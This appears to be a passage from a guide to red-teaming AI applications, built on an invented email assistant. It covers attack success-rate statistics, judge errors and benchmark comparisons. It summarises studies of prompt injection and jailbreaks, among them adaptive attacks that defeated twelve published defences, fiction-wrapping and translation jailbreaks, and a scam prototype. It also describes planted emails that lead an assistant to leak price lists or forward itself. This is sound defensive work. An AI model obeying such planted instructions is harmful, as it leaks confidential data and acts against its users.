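Before starting the attacker, a tester can run a harmless script on the attacker's machine that tries to contact a forbidden address, open the judge's files and exceed the request limit. If any of these attempts succeeds, the tester should delay the run. The test copy of the email assistant needs the same check, because the attacker may get it to contact an outside system that the attacker cannot reach directly.

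## Measuring how often an attack works

An automated attacker can produce thousands of results overnight, which the team usually summarizes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If a planted email gets the email assistant to send out the price list in six of 200 attempts, the attack success rate is 3%. The rate depends on the test as well as the assistant, so it can change if the testers count different attempts, allow more tries, alter the settings or use another judge.

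### Attempts, submissions and goals

The choice of what to count as an attempt can change the success rate fourfold. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, entrants could try an attack in a chat, see how the AI agent responded and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% if every chat counts as an attempt and 12.8% if only submissions do.

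Both figures are correct, but the 12.8% covers only attacks whose results someone had already seen and thought worth submitting, so it poorly predicts how often a new attempt would work. Dziemian and colleagues divide by the number of chats, which gives a better forecast, although it may be too low because nobody judged the chats that entrants chose not to submit. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in only 0.5% of chats, but entrants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

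In research on jailbreaks, "attack success rate" often means the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once within a set number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading for this measure because it suggests a share of attacks. Suppose the 200 attempts on the email assistant were ten attempts at each of 20 goals, such as leaking the price list or changing a payment date. The six successes are 3% of the attempts, but the attacker reached 30% of the goals if each success was on a different goal, and 5% if all six were on the same one.

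When researchers count the goals an attack achieves, it can rank higher just because it gets more tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests. An attack that repeatedly rephrases a request succeeded on 64% of them, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers per request, the rephrasing attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Part of the fall may have happened because the rephrasing attack also lost four of its five starting points, but a tester could not have determined which attack was better from either ranking alone.

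### What six successes in 200 attempts can show

A rate from 200 attempts is only an estimate, because another 200 would probably produce a different number of successes. Testers can show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval suits rare events. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, its centre and margin are:

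```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Six successes in 200 attempts give an interval centred on 3.9% with a margin of 2.5 points, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. With no successes, it shrinks to a single point at zero, as if there were no uncertainty.

An attacker who can send many emails cares more about succeeding at least once than about the success rate of a single try. If every try has the same chance p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 3%, this is about 26% in ten tries and 95% in 100. Because p is uncertain, the chance in ten tries could reasonably be anywhere from 13% to 48%.

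#### When some attacks always work

The formula fails badly if the chance of success differs between attacks. Suppose the testers sent 200 different wordings once each, and six always work while the other 194 never do. The success rate is still 3%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 3% chance of success, because repeating a wording that never works doesn't help. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings from the list has an almost 99% chance, and one who learns which six work will succeed every time.

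A total of six successes is consistent with either six wordings that always work or a 3% chance of success for every wording. Testers can find out which with only 60 more runs, ten for each of the six successful wordings. They should expect about two successes if every wording has a 3% chance, and 60 if the six always work.

Real attacks seem to fall between these extremes. Many attacks that had succeeded in the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them against the same models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that an attack worked on nearly every try for some harmful requests but rarely worked for a long tail of others.

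Such differences also make the Wilson interval too narrow when testers run each wording several times. Testers learn less about how a new wording will perform from running 20 wordings ten times each than from running 200 wordings once each. The team should therefore report the success rate for each wording as well as the overall rate.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to forecast how often an attack will succeed over many tries when some requests are easier to get through than others. They assume that each request's chance of success is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a few tries at each request. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion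 to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries at each request and α comes from the fitted curve. For example, if α is 0.4 and half the requests have failed on all of their first 100 tries, about 20% should still have failed after 1,000 (0.5 × 0.1^0.4).

In Feng and colleagues' tests, forecasts of attack success over 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single try but more successful by 15 tries. The forecasts depend on the shape of the curve, though, and the split in *Depth, Not Breadth* was too sharp for a beta distribution to fit. Teams using this method should check at least one forecast against a longer run.

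#### When no attempt succeeds

If an attack fails in all 200 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%. An attack with that rate would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.985^200), so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. An attack that works 1.5% of the time is dangerous if an attacker can repeat it, because it has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

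Under the plan for the email assistant, an approach that fails in all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Few teams would do this for every approach, so it makes sense to reserve tests this long for the outcomes that would do the most damage. Even then, the upper limit on the success rate applies only to the attacks the team tried.

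### How judge errors change the rate

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. It nearly always is when it only has to check whether the test server received the price list, but for many harms it has to interpret what an answer means.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the results with three judges. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. A trained classifier gave it 62.7%, and a language model with written scoring instructions gave it 2.7%. The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge was wrong to count these as successes, since they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help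 with the request. The true rate may not be 2.7% either, because nobody had checked the language model's accuracy as a judge on this task.

Neither judge is always stricter, so testers can't treat either one's rate as a lower limit. DeepInception's measured success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language-model judge.

#### A worked example

Suppose that a team wants to know how often an attack makes the email assistant misrepresent a supplier's contract, and that the true rate is 3%. The team uses a model as the judge, which catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the expected results are:

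| | Judge flags a success | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Real failure | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

The judge's reported success rate is about 4.6%, roughly 1.5 times the true rate, and about 42% of the attempts it flags as successes are failures. Failures vastly outnumber successes, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If the true rate were above about 17%, the same judge's missed successes would outnumber its false flags, and the reported rate would be too low.

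These error rates are realistic for a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism caught 87.1% of real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the rest. That task did not involve attacks, which tend to make judging harder.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly flags:

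```
reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)
true rate     = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
```

In the example, (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives 0.03, the correct rate. The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges, along with a confidence interval that also includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

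#### How many answers people need to label

To learn the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of the answers, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include answers the judge did not flag, or the team will not learn how many successful attacks the judge missed.

The size of this labelled sample can matter more than the number of attacks. Suppose the team estimates the error rates from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 6% for the corrected rate, even after 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 2% to 4%. Labelling more successes would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide where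 further labels would help most.

The correction works poorly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of TPR − FPR, so halving that difference makes the variance about four times as large. The corrected rate can then be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. It can also be negative. If the judge in the example reported a rate of 1%, the formula would give −1.1%, which suggests that the false-positive rate from the labelled sample is too high for this test.

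The formula cannot correct the measured rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it was meant to find, and it reported no faults in one set of conversations. A near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate, so a person needs to read some of the conversations.

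#### Judging outputs under attack

A judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers may do much worse on answers to attacks, which can be garbled or written in an odd style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. An attack called Best-of-N tries many small random changes to a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

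This test was harder than a judge's normal work. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. A judge that counts only useful help as harmful would disagree with them on those answers without being wrong. The study is still good evidence that a single flag proves little, but it doesn't show that judges are right only half the time on all outputs. A team should measure its judge on answers to its own attacks.

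False positives also build up over repeated tries. If an attack never works, the judge wrongly flags 2% of failures, and its errors are independent, 100 tries will produce at least one false success about 87% of the time. A judge may be accurate enough to measure single attempts but useless for deciding whether an attacker ever reached a goal.

Nguyen and colleagues got results that fit this pattern when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each with no jailbreak. They checked the answers with a keyword judge, a classifier and a language-model judge, none of which found a success on a single try. After 100 tries, the keyword judge found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and the language-model judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, though without formal criteria. Repetition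 therefore exposed harmful answers that a single try had missed, but the keyword judge was probably wrong about more than half of the requests.

### When two rates can be compared

Companies often want to know which of two models is safer, or which attack is more dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them researchers at Microsoft, argue that published success rates often cannot support such conclusions. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and argue that comparing rates is meaningful only if the quantities are worth comparing and the rates measure them validly.

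They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive for two years on a new treatment than survive for three years on the old one, that does not show that the new treatment is better. A larger trial would not help, because it would only make the same wrong comparison more precisely.

#### A formal threat model

To state what a rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

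- **s** is the success criterion, the exact rule for which responses to a request count as harmful. It represents a perfect judge, which the team's real judge can only approximate.
- **D** is the goal distribution, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how likely each of them is. The requests in the test are a sample from it.
- **C** is the set of conditions, including what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and what limits apply.

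An attack's success rate is the probability that it achieves a goal drawn from a specified distribution, as judged by a specified success criterion and under specified test conditions. Researchers must also say how they combine several tries at the same goal, because the probability of at least one success in 50 tries differs from the probability of success on a single try.

For the email assistant, s might be that a confidential document reaches someone not entitled to it. D might cover documents a competitor would want, and C might let a stranger send ten emails without seeing any replies. If another company's test lets the attacker read every reply, its rate estimates a different quantity, even if both companies call it the attack success rate.

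A team rarely knows D with any confidence, since nobody has a representative sample of future attacks. Stating the assumed D still helps, because a reader who expects different attackers can see that the rate may not apply.

#### The repeated-sampling experiment

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to an earlier study, which reported that Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the settings controlling how a model chooses its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 31%. For Generation Exploitation, the study collected 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and then selected the most promising. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, it collected one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of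 which attack is better.

They then tested whether the settings themselves made much difference by sending 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and collecting 49 answers to each request at each setting. On the larger of the two chat models, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

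The extra randomness at higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes largely cancelled out in the average success rate for single answers. Over 49 tries, however, a small chance can become a large one, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once went up. The result was less clear on the smaller chat model, where the single-answer rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

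Chouldechova and colleagues also compared elaborate jailbreaks with repeating a plain request. Another study had reported success rates for 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but had tried each plain request only once as a baseline. They sent that study's 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The earlier study had reported a similar rate, 88%, for its best jailbreak on that model, and less than 60% for many of the others.

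This is a strong argument for giving the baseline as many tries as the attack, which Nguyen and colleagues also recommend, but weaker evidence that plain repetition is as dangerous as a good jailbreak. The two figures come from different judges, and with 50 tries per request, false flags could account for some of the 83%. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the category for political activities, they found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

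#### Valid measurement

Those harmless requests break the second condition, because a model that answers them hasn't done anything wrong. A test of the email assistant could have the same flaw if it counted every email to an outsider as a leak, including ordinary replies that employees ask the assistant to send.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This can happen if it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. In practice, researchers have found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for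 a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce very different kinds of answer.

Even a fair comparison may need more attempts than a team expects. Suppose the company is choosing between two models for the email assistant, and an attack succeeds six times in 200 with one and twice in 200 with the other. The first rate is three times the second, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and the intervals, 1.4% to 6.4% and 0.3% to 3.6%, overlap considerably. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, the team would need nearly 800 independent attempts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

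Many red-team exercises don't need a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt those that aim to show a failure is possible, since one confirmed leak of the price list proves that the assistant can leak it. Even so, the OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report how often they could reproduce an agent's failure rather than a single pass or fail.

Researchers often cannot repair a bad comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the earlier studies' records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If a team logs the goal, full output and judge's score for each attempt, anyone who later prefers a different judge or denominator can recalculate the rate without repeating the attacks.

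## How this differs from a formal model evaluation

A formal model evaluation tests a model with a fixed protocol and scoring rule so that people can compare the results. The most common kind is a benchmark, a shared set of test cases with an agreed way of marking the answers. Before a company rents a model for its email assistant, it can usually look up the model's safety scores from these evaluations. A good score is a reason to choose one model over another, but it can't replace red-teaming the finished product.

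| | Red-teaming an application | Formal model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The whole product, with its data, tools and permissions | A model, sometimes with a standard set of tools |
| Question | How could someone cause harm through this product? | How does this model score beside others, or beside its last version? |
| Choice of cases | Testers pick the next attack from what the last one revealed | The designers choose the cases in advance, and every model gets the same ones |
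| Repeatability | Others can repeat a finding, but another team would take a different path | Others can rerun the whole test |
| Stopping rule | Time or money runs out, or the team has covered its plan | The model has finished every case |
| Output | Findings, with steps to reproduce them | A score |
| Who sees it | The product's owner, and sometimes its suppliers | Often the public |

The stopping rule affects how to interpret a test that finds no failures. Passing every case in a benchmark has a precise but narrow meaning, but when a red team finds nothing, the reader needs to know who looked, where and for how long.

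### A good model in a bad application, and the reverse

Suppose the company builds the email assistant on a model that resisted every planted instruction in a benchmark, but the assistant's search index ignores document permissions. When a junior employee asks about next year's staff costs, the assistant answers from the salary file. The model's resistance to planted instructions doesn't prevent this leak, because the question is reasonable, the document is relevant, and nothing in the model's input shows that the employee isn't allowed to read it.

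Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a real case in which the flaw was outside the model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server contact the company's internal systems.

A weak model can also be safe enough for a limited job. Suppose another model obeys planted instructions in 30% of a benchmark's cases, but the company uses it only to sort incoming mail into "sales", "support" and "other". The model has no tools, and the surrounding software rejects any answer except those three words. An attacker could get an email misfiled but do little else. The 30% failure rate would matter if the company later let the model send messages.

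### What each method does well

Microsoft's red team leaves safety benchmarking to other teams at the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure predefined harms, so they can miss new harms that come with a model's new abilities. When models became more persuasive, the red team investigated whether a scammer could use one. The testers jailbroke a model by telling it that nobody would be hurt, described persuasion techniques to it, and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation. Their prototype showed that an automated scam was technically possible, but it did not measure how many people would fall for it.

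They also argue that no set of benchmarks can cover every setting in which people use a model. They still consider red-teaming and benchmarking complementary, because red-teaming can suggest new benchmarks and a benchmark makes it easy to compare many models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how useful such comparisons can be. Reflection AI, which released the open-weight model Beam in November, tested 11 models against the same attack, a message in an email or other tool result that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something for the attacker first. In 949 runs per model, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against Beam and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. It succeeded in 17.9% of runs against DeepSeek V4 Flash and never against the newer V4.1 Flash, so the test also shows changes between versions.

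The company then added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data. Beam's rate fell to 0.3% and Inkling's to 1.1%. The attack and the tasks had not changed, so the policy probably caused the drop. A red team that invented new attacks for each round could not have isolated the policy's effect so easily.

Outsiders can check much of this work, since anyone can download Beam, and the tasks and the attack come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. But the scores are not comparable with published AgentDojo results because Reflection AI ran the models in its own software. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an agent that completes fewer tasks is harder to misuse. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 1.2% but completed only 61% of its tasks even without an attack. Reflection AI also warns that the results cover one fixed attack and do not measure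 resistance to attackers who adapt.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Attacks can succeed far more often when testers adapt them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

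The researchers' automated attacks included an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning and a search in which a model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also used a gradient-based attack on one defence.

The defences fell into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a computer-optimised instruction meant to block jailbreaks.
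- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

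The researchers tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo with several models. These are the success rates for two of them:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
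| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the researchers evaded it every time.

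The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with fixed attacks most clearly. The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. But the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made models no more robust, which fits the Gemini results. On GPT-5 Mini, though, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, because the success rate varies a lot between runs.

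#### The human competition

The human part of the study was the contest that Willison described, in which entrants beat every defence they faced. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the defences. Entrants wrote text for a tool to return to the agent, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, so entrants had a reason to keep shortening an attack after it worked.

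At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because it compares as many as several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three entrants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Most individual submissions failed, and a defence could lower the success rate further. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defence cut it from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would be valuable against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

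#### What this means for fixed attack sets

A near-zero rate on a fixed set shows that a defence stops the attacks in the set, but it is weak evidence about new attacks, especially if the developers used similar examples to build the defence. The adaptive results, however, do not predict how often a stranger would succeed against the email assistant. Someone who sends an employee a single email doesn't have the plentiful computing power that the researchers assumed, and can't see the detectors' confidence scores, which their search used.

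Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still worth having against unskilled attackers. However, with either the PIGuard or Protect AI filter in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

The study left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. An email assistant built this way could decide to read a supplier's message and summarise it, and the message could not add a step that sends a file. This design suits fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. Still, because the study excluded it, the results are evidence against 12 particular defences, not against every way of limiting an attack.

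The researchers also argue that training on attacks gives real protection only if the training keeps generating new attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced nine months later, follows this approach. A defence trained this way still needs testing by an attacker that took no part in the training.

### How exploration becomes a dataset

Someone has to explore a model's weaknesses before anyone can build a fixed attack set. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked their 22 interviewees how they turned such exploration into datasets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, while the other two saw it as classification, such as recognising hate speech.

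Ten interviewees reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One of these interviewees found that the hundred-odd harmful actions in a popular dataset were mostly the same few actions reworded. Interviewees who built their own datasets also had to decide which harms to include. One collected examples of social stigma, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

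Four interviewees collected conversations between people and models. One set 22 categories of harm in advance, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six. Setting categories in advance makes results easier to compare, but testers may overlook a harm that fits none of them. A team may also have to automate the judging if it collects too many conversations for people to read, as when one interviewee's competition produced more than two million, and an automated judge has its own definition of harm built in.

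Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single messages, which leaves out gradual escalation over a conversation. Their work also lost local context. One researcher struggled to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Interviewees rarely considered who would be harmed, such as children or older people.

A finding about the email assistant could lose its meaning in the same way. Suppose a tester poses as a supplier and, after several friendly emails, gets the assistant to send out a confidential price list. In a dataset, this might become a one-line request to send a document to an address, which is an ordinary office task that a model would be wrong to refuse. To preserve the finding, the team would have to save the emails, the document and its permissions as well as the prompt. AgentDojo keeps some of this context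 by giving the model simulated tools and messages.

The interviews are better evidence about people who make benchmarks than about red teams at companies, since fifteen interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry. Someone hired to attack a particular product starts with much of the context that these datasets lack.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Red-teaming has its own weaknesses as evidence of safety. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn that red-teaming can become security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. They studied six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, along with 104 research papers and public comments sent to NIST.

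Testers found harmful behaviour in all six exercises, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. Examples of the findings were published for only three, and the reports were often vague about fixes. Some testers had less than an hour and kept returning to harms that were easy to produce. With no agreed definition of red-teaming or standard for reporting it, a company could say it had red-teamed a model without disclosing what it had tested or fixed.

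Feffer and colleagues note that in every case they examined, red-teaming exposed problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they object to treating it as an answer to every safety concern. They want reports to state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what fixes followed and what other tests the developer ran.

No developer withheld a model, but this is weak evidence that red-teaming is theatre, because a developer can reasonably release a product after fixing a problem. The vague reporting is stronger evidence, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether problems were fixed before release. Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents, mostly about models rather than applications, and acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

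*Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that red-teaming helps companies maintain an image of safe and responsible innovation. That may be true, but a company that was serious about safety would also publicise its testing, so publicity alone is weak evidence of a company's motives.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues among the sceptics and respond by explaining how Microsoft's team works. The explanation is only partly convincing. They describe repeated rounds of attack and repair on the Phi-3 models, but only one of their five case studies, the one about the video product, ends with a fix. They also argue that no system can be completely secure, and that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The goal is sensible, but outsiders would need evidence of those costs to judge whether a company had met it.

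Other responses accept that red-teaming is not enough. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes opening it to the public as part of a broader system of testing and evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues report that Anthropic has called it a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. Majumdar and colleagues think that much of what companies call red-teaming could become routine, structured testing. These positions are all compatible with the main demand of Feffer and colleagues, that developers report what they did and what changed as a result.

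### Where the two methods meet

Some evaluations now use an adaptive attacker within a fixed protocol. In one of Reflection AI's tests, 13 models each had to continue a task from the point where the next step would be harmful. Eight never took that step. In a second test, another model played a malicious user who adapted to each reply for up to 15 turns, and the same eight models failed at rates from 4.4% to 37.0%. Every model faced the same scenarios, turn limit and scoring rule, so the rates are comparable even though the conversations differed. Part of the increase may come from stricter scoring, since the second test could count one practical step towards the harm as a failure even if the model later refused.

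Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan, a security company, to attack Beam with an automated red-teamer that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the red-teamer eventually found a prompt injection that worked. Beam's 3.1% on the fixed test would have been little indication of this.

People also attacked the model. Two contractors spent 1,500 hours on it, and Reflection AI's staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours. The company used failures from earlier rounds in training. It reports the hours and the types of harm, but not how many failures the testers found or how serious they were, so by the standard of Feffer and colleagues it reports the effort much better than the results.

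Government institutes also combine human attacks with formal evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart helped build Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where members of the public attack leading models in shared scenarios. The UK institute also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This gives open-ended human attacks a result that people can track over time, although it depends partly on the experts' skill and what they learned from earlier systems.

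## Writing up a finding, fixing it and testing again

A write-up must give a developer who was not at the test enough information to repeat the finding, judge how much it matters and choose a repair. The invented example below uses the altered delivery schedule from the indirect-injection test, with 200 questions instead of 20.

### A finding about the email assistant

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
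| Summary | A supplier's document can make the assistant send a confidential price list to an outsider |
| Versions | Assistant build 4.2; system prompt 31; the model version of 9 November 2026; email filter 1.8; temperature 0.3; mailbox, search and sending tools on |
| Access path | Anyone who can email an attachment to the purchasing department. The company's software files it automatically, and the search tool can then retrieve it. The attacker needs no account |
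| Steps | 1. Submit the harmless schedule, ask the 200 questions in list Q2 and confirm that the assistant sends nothing. 2. Remove it and email test file F7 from an outside address. 3. Wait until the file's unique phrase appears in the index. 4. Ask the same questions, each in a new conversation. 5. Check the test address for the price list |
| Observed rate | 30 of 200 runs (15%; 95% interval 11% to 21%). The search tool returned the schedule in 120 runs, the model asked to send the price list in 30 of those, and the software sent it all 30 times. With the harmless schedule, 0 of 200 |
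| Consequence | An outsider receives confidential prices in a message from the employee's account, while the employee sees an ordinary answer |
| Affected users | The 140 employees who may open price lists, and the customers whose prices are in them |
| Weakness | The gateway sends mail without approval after the model has read outside text |
| Suggested repair | Hold messages to new outside addresses until the employee approves them; remove hidden text when filing documents |
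| Owner and deadline | Head of the assistant's development team; 14 days |

The report leaves out the attack text because its readers may include managers and suppliers, who don't need a working attack. The team keeps the exact file, F7, in a restricted store for the developers, who need it because a small change of wording can alter the result. The interval applies only to that file.

The OWASP AI Exchange also counts gaps in coverage as findings. If the team had no time to test scanned attachments, the report should list them as an untested route. When a flaw is in another company's product, the team has to tell that company too, and the company may require other details through its reporting form or bounty programme.

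### How severe is a flaw in an agent?

For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends judging severity by how far the system acts alone, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. The team could use these criteria to rank the price-list leak against two other invented findings, both of which start with a planted email:

| Rank | What the assistant does | Observed rate | Acts alone? | Persists? | Spreads? | Can anyone undo it? |
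|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forwards the email to all the employee's contacts | 4 of 200 | Yes | In every mailbox it reaches | Yes | Only in part |
| 2 | Sends the price list to an outsider | 30 of 200 | Yes | Until someone removes the document | No | No |
| 3 | Adds a false payment deadline to the employee's calendar | 80 of 200 | Yes, but a person makes the payment | Until someone deletes the entry | No | Usually |

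The forwarded email comes first although it has the lowest success rate. If each employee has 100 colleagues as contacts, and each colleague's assistant reads the email once with the same 2% chance of forwarding it, every success leads to two more on average, so the attack could keep growing until somebody stops it.

The other two are closer in priority. The leak ranks higher because the company can't recall a leaked price list, whereas an employee can delete a false deadline and might notice it before paying. If another program paid invoices automatically by their calendar dates, the deadline should probably rank above the leak.

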